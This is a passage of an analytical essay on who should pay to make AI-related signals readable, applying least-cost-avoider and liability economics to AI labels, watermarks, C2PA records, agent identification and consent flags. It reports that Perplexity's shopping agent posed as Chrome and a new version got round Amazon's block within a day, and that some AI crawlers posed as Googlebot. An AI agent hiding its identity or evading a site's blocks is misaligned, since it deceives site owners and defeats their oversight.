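# Who should pay to make signals readable between people and AI systems

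## Signals between people and machines, and who can supply them

Generative AI systems make pictures, video and text that many people cannot tell from human work. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, visit shops and news sites through the same web pages that people use. People and machines therefore need facts about each other that they cannot see directly, such as whether AI made a video, whether a website's visitor is a person, or whether a photographer lets AI companies train on her pictures. Someone who knows such a fact can state it, or someone who does not can try to work it out, and the costs of these two approaches fall on different people. One answer to who should pay is the least-cost-avoider rule from law and economics, which says, roughly, that it should be whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

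### Two cases

In November 2026, a post on Meta's social network Threads showed "powerful waves" crossing the shoreline at Gordon's Bay, South Africa. No established news outlet had reported such waves, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), and an earlier copy of the video on TikTok carried the label "Contains AI-generated media". Whoever generated the clip knew it was AI-generated, but viewers needed to know too, and a label on TikTok doesn't inform people who see a copy elsewhere.

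In a Washington Post test, eight social platforms received a video file containing data that identified it as AI-generated, but almost none of that information reached viewers. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, checked that the file contained signed data naming Sora and OpenAI, and uploaded it with the default settings. All eight platforms stripped out the data. Only YouTube showed any notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which didn't mention AI and was visible only to viewers who clicked through to the description. OpenAI had also put an invisible mark in its Sora videos, but it kept the tool that reads the mark for internal use.

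Platforms have improved only slightly since then. A journalist at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

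The other case involves Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) uses the court's opinion to explain how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of what the browser shows, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next. The browser interacts with Amazon's store as any browser would. It identifies itself as Google Chrome in its user-agent string, the short line of text every browser sends to tell a website what it is.

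Here the shopper and Perplexity know that software is doing the clicking, and Amazon wants to know too. In an October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), gave the reasons. An agent may miss the best price or delivery option, attackers may hijack it to reach customers' data, and a store cannot monitor or restrict an agent it cannot recognise. Amazon identified Comet's agent without Perplexity's help in August 2025 and blocked it. By Kaba's account, Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours, and Amazon had to start tracing the agent again. He wrote that "all of this could have been avoided" had Perplexity been open about its agent.

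Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Amazon is entitled to this information. Amazon likened Comet to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from. Perplexity likened it to Safari filling in an address at the checkout, which nobody expects a browser to announce. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, written by a former Mozilla technologist for Educated Guesswork, takes the browser's side. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, and an agent can ignore them, so the store has a commercial reason to keep agents out as well as a protective one. Other browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, already identify themselves as Chrome much of the time, because websites often withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. By the same argument, a site that can insist on knowing about an AI assistant could also insist on knowing about an ad blocker.

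Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated it, holding that under the federal anti-hacking statute the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" the store. The court left that ruling in place in September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The holding is narrow. As the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it rests on the design of Perplexity's Comet browser, in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. For now, hacking law does not give Amazon a way to make Perplexity declare its agent, so Amazon still has to detect the agent itself.

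### Four signals

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made and edited. The best-known format is Content Credentials, which The Washington Post tested. The signature protects the record against tampering, but anyone can remove the entire record.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider places in AI output for a matching detector to find. It is part of the picture, sound or text itself, so it may survive copying that destroys a record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) notes that an AI watermark should still be detectable after someone alters the content, unlike a digital signature, which should break when someone alters the document.

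Agent identification is any way of tying an AI agent's traffic or actions to the agent, its maker or its user. A cryptographic signature on every request is strong identification, while a name in the user-agent string is weak because anyone can type it. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), seven had makers who published stable names and network addresses that others could check, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

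A consent flag is a machine-readable statement of whether others may use some content or personal data, and for what. A familiar example is robots.txt, a file in which a website owner lists crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) and the pages each may fetch. Consent flags carry information in the opposite direction from the other three signals, from a person who knows what use is allowed to an AI company's software that needs to read it.

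### Declaring and guessing

All four are declared signals, meaning information that a person or machine already has and supplies on purpose. An inferred signal is a guess at the same information from content or behaviour. People and machines can supply both kinds. To declare that AI made a video, an uploader can tick a box, or the video model can write a watermark into every frame. To infer it, a viewer might notice that a hand has six fingers, or a detector might score the pixels.

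A December 2026 clip of a woman freeing a deer from a crash barrier attracted nearly all of these signals. The caption on X presented the rescue as real, although the post carried a "Made with AI" label. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) found that the barrier changed shape throughout and a two-way highway turned into a one-way road. Four AI-content detectors, which judge from the content alone, put the chance of AI between 73% and 99.9%; the two lower scores came from the full video and the two higher ones from a single frame. The checkers also ran the frame through the public detector for SynthID, Google's watermark, which identified a source rather than giving a probability, reporting that the frame was made or edited "with Google AI". A year earlier, The Washington Post had reported that the public could not use Google's tool, so a watermark once useful only to Google has become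 useful to outsiders.

Inferred and declared signals fail for different reasons. Inference is hard because developers train generative systems to produce output that resembles human work, which, as Susser and colleagues observe, sets detector makers against AI providers. With watermarking, the two work together. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as Sora, on Sora videos without watermarks. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos in 78% to 95% of prompts. Declared signals fail when the party with the information is unwilling to disclose it, as Perplexity was.

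In practice, declarations and traces often support each other. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists four things a website can use to tell its visitors apart: the name they give, their network address, the technical fingerprint of their software, and their behaviour over time. Only the name is a plain declaration, but a site can check it by comparing the visitor's network address with the addresses that a provider publishes. The address, which would otherwise only support a guess about who is visiting, then serves to confirm the stated name.

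Consent flags can fail because a website owner who wants to refuse AI crawlers has to know who they are. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put traceable strings on test websites and used them to match each chatbot to the visitors that had collected its material. The visitors that collected material for two of the chatbots, Qwen and Reka, used the names Googlebot and Chrome, so blocking every known AI crawler by name would not have kept them out.

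### The parties

| Party | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops a generative AI system and offers it to others | OpenAI with Sora, Perplexity with Comet |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system to make or publish something | Whoever generated the flood video |
| Platform | Hosts and shows content that others upload | TikTok, Threads, YouTube |
| Recipient | Sees, reads or hears the content, or deals with the agent | A viewer on Threads |
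| Website owner | Runs a site that agents and crawlers visit | Amazon |
| Rights holder | Owns rights in a work, or is the person whom the data describe | A photographer with an online portfolio |
| Regulator | Writes or enforces the rules | A state legislature, a data protection authority |

One company can fill several of these roles. Indicator's guide to AI labels notes that Google and Meta both make generators and run platforms, as OpenAI has done since it launched Sora as a social app. The guide also says regulators have focused more on the makers of generators than on the platforms where the output circulates. Companies can also pass responsibility to one another by contract or by habit. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

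### What it means to pay

Financial costs are the easiest to see. In the Comet case, Amazon persuaded the district court that it had lost at least $5,000 within a year, the minimum for a civil claim under the hacking statute. Kaba's letter attributes Amazon's costs to tracking, investigation and new security measures. The time people spend is harder to see because nobody bills for it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) had to combine four sources and check them by hand to list 63 AI crawler names. A blogger who wants to refuse AI crawlers one at a time has to do the same work, and repeat it whenever a new crawler appears.

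A party that discloses its use of AI can also lose its audience. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) think disclosure is unlikely to suit providers' business interests. They note that OpenAI reportedly chose in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because it feared that people would use the product less. Agents that identify themselves as AI can lose access to websites. Chen and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites with software that differed only in the name it gave. Of the sites that served the software as Chrome, 21% refused it as ChatGPT-User and 0.5% refused it as Firefox. An AI company's own fetcher, which can back up its name with a published address, obtained 77% of the pages that had been refused to the researchers' unproven copy. The penalty therefore falls mostly on agents that are honest about being AI but cannot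 prove which AI they are.

Proof, however, can reduce privacy. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) want it to be possible to link an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. They concede that this means collecting user data that thieves may steal, and that a loss of anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only when someone has a legal claim, which would reduce these risks but not remove them.

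Errors also cause harm, and they come in two kinds. In a false positive, a viewer or detector mistakes a real video for AI, or a store mistakes a human customer for a bot. A false negative occurs when nobody notices that AI made a video. Viewers often make both kinds of error. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people, who recognised only 43% of the videos generated from text prompts and mistook more than a third of the real footage for AI. In a larger experiment, *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that 973 American adults judged 62.5% of clips correctly, on a test where guessing would score about half.

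The two mistakes hurt different people. A miss hurts the viewer who believes the fake flood footage, and then her friends if she passes it on. Xue and colleagues found that people who were overconfident in their judgments also said they were more willing to share the clips. A false alarm hurts the photographer whose genuine picture others dismiss as fake. Declared signals produce errors too. A stripped record leads to a miss if viewers take the missing label to mean the footage is real, and a label as vague as YouTube's is easy to misread even when it is accurate.

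The number of mistakes of each kind depends on both skill and the base rate, which is the share of items that AI made. Both experiments used equal numbers of real and AI clips, so their base rate was 50%. The base rate is very low in a family photo album and very high in a feed devoted to AI art, so the same detector with the same settings will make a different mix of mistakes in each. Where almost everything is genuine, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags as AI.

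### Three tests

An arrangement for supplying a signal has to pass three tests. The first is total cost, which includes the cost of errors as well as the bills, whoever bears them. The second is fairness in how that total is distributed, since the cheapest arrangement overall may put its costs on people who gain nothing from it or had no say. The third is reliability for oversight, which means that those responsible for monitoring AI systems, such as auditors or regulators, can depend on the signal even when its supplier would rather not provide it.

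Total cost, fairness and oversight can favor different answers. Putting an honest name in Comet's user-agent string would take Perplexity almost no effort and would have saved Amazon the work of identifying Comet, but the effect on total cost is less clear once the shoppers who would lose a tool they chose are counted. Whether they should bear that loss for the sake of the store's other customers is a question of fairness. For oversight, the string is weak evidence whoever wins the argument, because an auditor who counted agents by name would miss every one that calls itself Chrome.

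## The least-cost-avoider rule and when it works

The least-cost-avoider rule grew out of work by economists and lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s on pollution, accidents and straying cattle. Its reasoning starts from an argument that, under one condition, who bears the cost of a harm makes no difference to efficiency.

### When the parties can bargain

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) points out that when A harms B, restraining A to protect B harms A. People usually ask how to restrain A, but Coase asks which loss is greater. When a confectioner's machines disturb the doctor next door, for example, giving the doctor quiet means making fewer sweets. In the Comet case, Amazon loses if the agent hides, and the shopper loses if Amazon blocks the agent.

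In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and liability for the damage affects the two men's wealth but not the number of cattle. The crop sells for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than the $3 he will owe. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he makes the same choice. A fourth steer raises the total damage to $10, making a fence at $9 a year the cheaper remedy, whoever is liable.

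This result depends on bargaining being free, which Coase himself called "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If that costs more than the bargain is worth, they will not bargain, and the initial legal arrangement stays in place even if it is wasteful.

A missing signal makes bargaining harder still, because the parties must first find out who they are dealing with. Amazon could write to Perplexity only once it knew whose agent was in its store. A viewer who believed the Gordon's Bay clip on Threads did not know there was any information to buy. A website owner cannot negotiate with the operator of a crawler that is labeled as Chrome.

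### Who weighs, who acts and who funds

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out what to do when bargaining fails. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises his answer as a series of fallbacks. If nobody is sure whether an activity is worth the harm it does, the cost should go to the party best placed to compare the two. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is either, the cost should go to the party who can most easily pay the right one to act, so that a mistake can be corrected. One factory may be able to buy out its 10,000 neighbours more easily than they could join together to buy out the factory. By the same reasoning, wrongly putting a cost on an AI provider is safer than wrongly putting it on millions of viewers, because the provider can at least make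 contracts with platforms.

The fullest version of the test is in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). American courts often judged negligence by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant was at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to stop making this comparison and decide only which party was better placed to make it and act on the result. That party would then bear the cost of accidents and could decide for itself whether prevention was worth the money.

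They tried the test on a medicine that causes 0.0001% of its users to lose a leg. A warning achieves little, because a user cannot tell whether she is at risk. The manufacturer should bear the cost, because it can look for a safer substitute or for a medical test that identifies the people at risk. If such a medical test comes with the product, the user may become the better judge, but only if she has an alternative, as she would with a cosmetic but not with the only drug that will save her life. Labels on AI content are warnings too. The label "Altered or synthetic content", hidden in a video's description, hardly helps a viewer judge the clip, so under the least-cost-avoider test it would not justify leaving her with the cost of being fooled.

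Calabresi and Hirschoff also show how the wrong party can end up doing the work. Suppose an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a victim who could have prevented the accident for less than it cost received no compensation. An injurer who knew this might save his $5 and rely on the victim to spend $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Amazon's work in tracing Comet may be similarly wasteful, unless Perplexity would have lost access to the store by naming Comet honestly.

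The law can require one party to act and another to pay for it. Calabresi and Melamed made this point with a factory that pollutes its neighbour's air. Lawyers already knew three rules for such a case: the neighbour can forbid the pollution, the factory can pollute if it pays damages, or the factory can pollute freely unless the neighbour pays it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed added a fourth, under which the neighbour can make the factory stop but must compensate it. A legislature could treat marking the same way, by requiring every maker of an image generator to mark its output and having platforms or taxpayers reimburse the small makers.

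The fourth rule is hard to apply when many people benefit. If only volunteers pay, the others benefit for free, and if everyone must pay, someone has to work out how much each person gained. A government can also provide the money. In a note on drug makers, Calabresi and Hirschoff considered the risk that liability would drive useful producers out of business. They preferred a subsidy to exempting the producers from liability, and would finance it with a tax on whoever could avoid the costs most cheaply in the long run. The least-cost-avoider rule therefore addresses who should act. Who funds the action is a separate choice, and the party who pays first may pass the cost on to its customers.

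### How efforts combine

Finding one cheapest party makes sense only if one party's effort is enough. The economist Hal Varian studied this problem for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives each party i an expected payoff of

P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two parties, and F describes how the efforts combine. P is the probability that the system works, given the combined effort. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works, and pays cᵢ for each unit of its own effort. For a signal, "the system works" means the person who needs the fact receives it.

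Varian illustrates three forms of F with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the total work of its builders, F is the sum x₁ + x₂ (total effort). If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, F is the smaller of the two efforts (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, F is the larger effort (best shot).

Economists of accident law draw a similar distinction. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) call care "alternative" when more precaution by one party makes the other's less useful, and "joint" when it makes the other's more useful. They focus on the extreme form of alternative care, where one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. In one of their examples, which resembles the choice between declaring and guessing, the person who drafts a contract can write it more clearly, or the person who signs it can read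 it more carefully. A weakest-link chain is an extreme case of joint care, because one party's effort is worthless without the other's.

When the outcome depends on two parties' combined effort and nobody intervenes, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides. The total effort is too small, because the party doing the work ignores what the other gains. That party may also be the one with the higher cost. Suppose a unit of effort costs an agent's maker $1 and a store $4, while a working signal is worth $1 to the maker and $20 to the store. The store's ratio is 5 and the maker's is 1, so the store does the work at four times what it would cost the maker.

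Full liability on the cheaper party corrects both faults, a result that Varian lists as Fact 8. Let party 1 have the lower cost, and let it pay v₂, the other party's loss, whenever the system fails. Party 1 now stands to lose as much as both parties together. It adds effort until

(v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁

where P′ is the gain in probability from a little more effort. This is exactly the condition for the best total result. If the payment goes to party 2 as compensation, party 2 receives v₂ whether or not the system works, so it makes no effort. That is as it should be, since party 1 can do the job for less. Varian calls the result "somewhat delicate", because party 2 might even hope for a failure if the compensation were too generous.

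The same compensation fails in a weakest-link chain, where reliability depends on the smallest effort. A party who is sure of being fully compensated makes no effort, so the chain has no reliability. Varian's Fact 9 is that such a chain needs a standard of care for everyone. A court sets this standard at the best common level of effort, x*, at which (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂. Any party who falls short of x* and causes a failure pays for the other's loss.

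If party 2 meets the standard, party 1 will want to meet it too. Below x*, another unit of effort costs party 1 only c₁ but is worth more than c₁ + c₂ to it, because party 1 avoids both its own loss and the payment. Effort above x* achieves nothing, because party 2's effort is then the lower of the two. Worse outcomes can also be stable, since neither party gains by making more effort than the other. Varian answers that a published standard gives each party a reason to expect the other to meet it.

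The Washington Post's test of eight platforms shows a weakest-link problem. Every platform stripped the signed data out of OpenAI's Sora file, so viewers would have learned nothing more from that data if OpenAI had doubled its effort on it. Adding parties makes such a chain less reliable, because each new party may have very high costs. Adding parties improves reliability when their efforts add together, because a new party may have very low costs.

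Many signals mix the two patterns. Marking and detecting are alternatives, because a viewer can learn from either an intact mark or a detector that AI made a clip. But marking is itself a chain, because the provider has to write the mark and the platform has to keep it and show it.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 items, 200,000 of them made by AI. Marking costs providers $0.001 per AI item, and 70% of AI items arrive with a mark the platform can read. Each unidentified AI item does $0.05 of harm. A detector costs $0.002 per item, misses 5% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Each false accusation costs its victim $1. These figures are hypothetical, and the error rates of real detectors vary widely.

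Marking costs $200, and the 60,000 AI items that arrive without a readable mark do $3,000 of harm, for a total of $3,200. Running the detector on everything costs $2,000. It misses 10,000 AI items, which do $500 of harm, and wrongly flags 8,000 human items, which adds $8,000. In the third arrangement, the detector checks only the 860,000 items without a readable mark.

| Arrangement | Marking | Detector | Missed AI items | False accusations at $1 | Total | Total if a false accusation costs $0.10 |
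|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Marking alone | $200 | $0 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Detection alone | $0 | $2,000 | $500 | $8,000 | $10,500 | $3,300 |
| Marking, then detection of the unmarked rest | $200 | $1,720 | $150 | $8,000 | $10,070 | $2,870 |

If each false accusation costs $1, marking alone is easily the cheapest option, and both arrangements with a detector are worse than having no signal. At $0.10, combining marking with a detector is cheapest, and the switch happens at about $0.14. Whether the platform should run a detector therefore depends more on how much it hurts a photographer to have her picture wrongly called fake than on the detector's price.

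Marking also makes the detector's flags less reliable. When the detector checks everything, about one flag in 25 is wrong. When it checks only the unmarked items, it still produces 8,000 mistaken flags but has far fewer AI items left to find, so about one flag in eight is wrong. A platform that adopted marks but trusted the flags as much as before would be overconfident.

The $2,870 combination has the lowest total cost, but it leaves some parties worse off than marking alone. With marking alone, viewers bear $3,000 and providers $200. With the combination, viewers bear only $150, but the platform pays $1,720 and wrongly accused creators lose $800.

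Preserving more marks would save more than any change of detector. If 90% of AI items arrived with readable marks instead of 70%, marking alone would cost $1,200 in total, a saving of $2,000, which is ten times the cost of the marks themselves. If the platform stripped every mark, the providers' $200 would be wasted. A legislator who compared only the cost of marking with the cost of detecting would miss that the platform can cheaply prevent losses by leaving the marks in place.

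The example assumes that nobody puts an AI mark on a human picture, that nobody evades the marks or the detector, and that platforms can read marks for free. The assumption of no evasion is the most doubtful. People who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a mark, so the worst fakes would mostly be unmarked, and an average harm of $0.05 would understate their harm.

In one version of Varian's model, an attacker's effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender's cost of effort is lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps attacking. A mark may therefore be enough for someone who posts AI pictures of cats but fail against someone committing fraud, who has more to gain from defeating it.

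### When nobody knows who is cheapest

A real platform does not know what marking costs each provider, and providers do not know what detection costs the platform. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study this situation for alternative care. Either of two parties can prevent a harm h. Each knows its own cost of doing so but knows only the general spread of the other's, and they have to decide at the same time. The best that they can do is to follow cut-offs, acting whenever their own cost is low enough. Party 1's best cut-off is

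c₁* = (1 − F₂(c₂*))h

where F₂(c) is the probability that party 2's cost is below c. (This F is different from Varian's.) Party 1 should act if its cost is below the harm multiplied by the chance that party 2 will not act.

Now suppose a court makes the cheaper party liable after the event. Party 1 pays only if party 2 did not act either and also turns out to have had the higher cost. Its cut-off becomes

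ĉ₁ = (1 − F₂(ĉ₂))(1 − F₂(ĉ₁))h

Because the extra factor is less than one, the parties take too little care. Each party's precaution lowers the amount both expect to pay, so each leaves some of the precaution to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the tragedy of common safety.

The simplest case shows how large the effect might be. The harm is $100, and each party's cost of preventing it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If both costs were known, the party with the lower cost would act every time, at an average cost of about $33. If they are unknown, one of the best policies is for each party to act whenever its cost is below $50. Both then act in a quarter of cases and neither acts in another quarter, so prevention costs and harm together average $50. If the lower-cost party is liable, each party acts only when its cost is below about $38. Harm then occurs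 in 38% of cases instead of 25%, and the average total rises to nearly $53.

A fine for failing to act can do better because a party pays it whether or not any harm follows. With a $50 fine, a party whose cost of acting is $45 acts, a party whose cost is $60 pays the fine, and neither gains by relying on the other. The regulator has to know the spread of costs in each group and be able to check who acted, but it does not need to know any one party's cost. A court looking for the party with the lower cost would need to know both parties' actual costs.

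In finding an advantage for fines, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator, free of capture by industry, and fines that cost nothing to enforce. They also show that ordinary negligence law can match fines in this setting if courts fix a standard for each role in advance. That works for a truck driver and a cyclist, who are easy to tell apart, but not for the drivers of two similar cars. Providers and platforms are usually just as easy to tell apart, although a company that runs both a generator and a social app would have to meet two standards.

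In the $100 case, choosing liability over fines costs about $3, while not knowing who is cheaper costs about $17, so better information would be worth more than the better rule. If one group is usually cheaper by a clear margin, knowing that may be enough to decide who should act. When party 2's costs run only from $0 to $50, the best policy is to have party 2 act every time, even though party 1 will occasionally be cheaper. This argument could support a law that gives every AI provider the same duty to mark.

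Content usually moves from provider to platform, and the platform can check for a mark before deciding whether to run a detector. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that when two parties act in turn, the second should act whenever the first has not, and the first should act if its cost is below the second's average cost. If whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm bears all the liability, the harm is prevented, but the first party does nothing. In the $100 case, that costs $50 on average, compared with $37.50 under the best policy.

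They would use liability to reach the best policy by having the first party refund the second party's costs. A provider that did not mark its output would reimburse the platform for the detection it then needed. They doubt that courts could apply such a rule to ordinary accidents, since a court can hardly put a price on a motorist's decision to slow down. The rule may be easier to apply to detection, because a platform that pays per item can show the court its bills.

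Other writers are more tolerant of overlap. Cirace (1992), in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability*, argues that when it is unclear who should take care and care takes little effort, it can be efficient for people to do more than their share, as in defensive driving. That favours the combination in the worked comparison, but only if false accusations also do little harm. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that when nobody was careless, splitting the loss between injurer and victim may sometimes be best.

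### Getting the informed party to speak

People with information often don't gain by sharing it, which matters when ignorance is expensive. Menell and Meurer (2013), in *Notice Failure and Notice Externalities*, describe how inventors and creators can profit from keeping others uninformed about the intellectual property they own. The cost falls on other people, which makes it an externality, like smoke from a factory. Kevin Collins, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, writes that these people must pay to find out who the owners are, where their property begins and ends, how far their rights extend, and who is right in a dispute.

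In a talk about the paper, *Intangible Resources and Notice Externalities*, Menell (2012) observed that patent applicants earn nothing when clearer wording helps another inventor avoid infringing their rights. His main example was patent holder NTP's suit against the maker of the BlackBerry. The court awarded $23.1 million in damages, and the parties eventually settled for $612.5 million. When the patent office re-examined NTP's claims, it rejected 2,200 and confirmed 67.

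Menell's remedies include searchable registries, penalties and fees. Under one remedy, patent owners declare what their patent is worth. The declared value sets both the fee they pay and the most they can recover in court, which discourages them from declaring too much or too little.

The same problem arises with signals. A photographer who leaves it unclear whether AI companies may train on her work imposes search costs on them, but she may not know how to state her wishes in a form a crawler can read. Perplexity gained from its agent's resemblance to Chrome, and Amazon paid for the investigation. The cost falls on whoever has to investigate, whether that is a company or a blogger.

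Contract law can use default rules to make informed people speak up. A default applies when a contract doesn't address an issue, and scholars used to assume that the best default was whatever most parties would have agreed on. Ayres, in *Regulating Opt-Out*, recalls that he and Robert Gertner gave reasons in 1989 for sometimes choosing a different one. One alternative is the penalty default, a term that the better-informed party dislikes enough to reveal what it knows to avoid it. The textbook example is the English case of Hadley v. Baxendale, which limits damages for a broken contract to losses that the party that broke it could have foreseen. A mill owner who would be ruined by a late delivery therefore has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

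Chen and colleagues found that some websites refuse software that gives an AI agent's name but serve it when it calls itself Chrome. This is close to the reverse of a penalty default, because an agent's maker can be penalized for identifying the agent but not for leaving it unidentified. A penalty default would instead put unidentified software at a disadvantage, for instance by giving it slower service than software that signs its requests. It would also penalize people who have nothing to hide. If a platform treated every picture without a signed record as AI-made, photographers with older cameras would be penalized for lacking a record they could not easily provide.

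Ayres studies how people get out of a default, which can matter as much as the default itself. Under American sales law, a seller who wants to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability generally has to use the word "merchantability". At a Thai restaurant where the default was mild, Ayres insisted on very, very spicy food but got a moderate dish, and the server would not tell him which words would have worked. He later had more success ordering in Thai. A website owner who refuses crawlers in the wrong format has the same problem.

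### When judgement and control are in different hands

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that AI has made the whole approach out of date. In Segal's account, the rule suited accidents in which the person best placed to prevent a harm was often also best placed to judge whether prevention was worthwhile. With AI, these can be different people. When a medical, driving or credit system goes wrong, the doctor, driver or loan officer is visible at the scene and looks like the cheapest avoider, but has little control over the developers, platforms and opaque models that created the risk. Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern the risk across the whole system. Signs of this role include control over the training data, the model's design and the monitoring of its use.

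The objection is sound against courts that simply blame the last person to touch the system. It is weaker against the original test, which Segal builds on. Calabresi and Hirschoff asked who could best weigh the costs and act on the result. They conceded in a note that one party might be better at weighing the costs and another at acting, in which case a court has to compare their advantages. A doctor who can override a system but cannot see its error rate does poorly in that comparison, as does a person who posts an AI video without knowing whether the file carries a mark.

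Part of the objection still stands, because comparing advantages picks out a single party, and so does Segal's alternative. His criteria would point to OpenAI for the Sora clip in The Washington Post's test, but OpenAI controlled the model and not the platforms that removed its signed data. If one party knows where the AI content is and another decides what viewers see, their precautions are joint care, and by Varian's result each needs its own standard. The provider's standard would have to include sharing what it knows, for instance by giving platforms a tool that reads its marks.

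Calabresi's last fallback for dealing with the split is to charge whoever can most cheaply get the right party to act. A provider that had to pay for unlabelled copies of its videos would have a reason to bargain with platforms to keep its marks, which viewers could not do themselves. This works only if the provider has something to bargain with. Google can settle the matter internally because it owns YouTube, but a small start-up whose users all post to Instagram has little to offer Meta.

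## Signed provenance records on media files

With a provenance record, an AI company can state that its model made a picture, or a camera maker can state that a camera took it. The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A record has to pass through a camera or AI system, editing software and usually a platform before a viewer can use it.

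### How a photograph gets its record

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera records statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone changed the picture. It then signs the statements and the hash together with a secret key. C2PA's term for the signed bundle is a manifest.

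Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these are X.509 certificates, the type websites also use. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature, the M11-P, in October 2023, and Google has since added it to its Pixel phones.

The camera maker pays first for this step, which needs hardware as well as software to produce a trustworthy record. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), reports that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results. The camera needs a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps the signing key away from the rest of the device. Published figures for how much this adds to a camera's cost are hard to find.

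At least the most basic certificates have a published price. The certificate seller SSL.com has had a free tier since June 2026. Its page *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* lists one free certificate a year and 2,500 timestamps, which are signed statements of when a file existed. Another of its pages, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, lists 10,000 timestamps. The free certificate is Level 1, and customers who want Level 2, which is for products with stronger security, have to ask about an enterprise tier. DigiCert, a competitor, refers customers to an account representative.

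Before getting a certificate, the maker of a camera or editing program must put the product through C2PA's conformance programme, which probably costs more than the certificate itself. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, SSL.com acknowledges that this extra rigour costs money and asks who gets left out. Volunteers who maintain a free photo editor can't spread the expense over millions of devices as a phone maker can. Owners of early devices may also lose out, because C2PA replaced its interim list of trusted certificates on January 1, 2026, and checking software no longer has to accept signatures that depend on the old list.

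### Edits and uploads

When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, its hash changes. If her program supports C2PA, it adds an entry describing the crop, computes a new hash and signs the result with its own certificate, keeping the camera's manifest as part of the history. The software firm pays for this, as Adobe does in its Creative Cloud programs. If her program does not support C2PA, the chain of signed records ends there.

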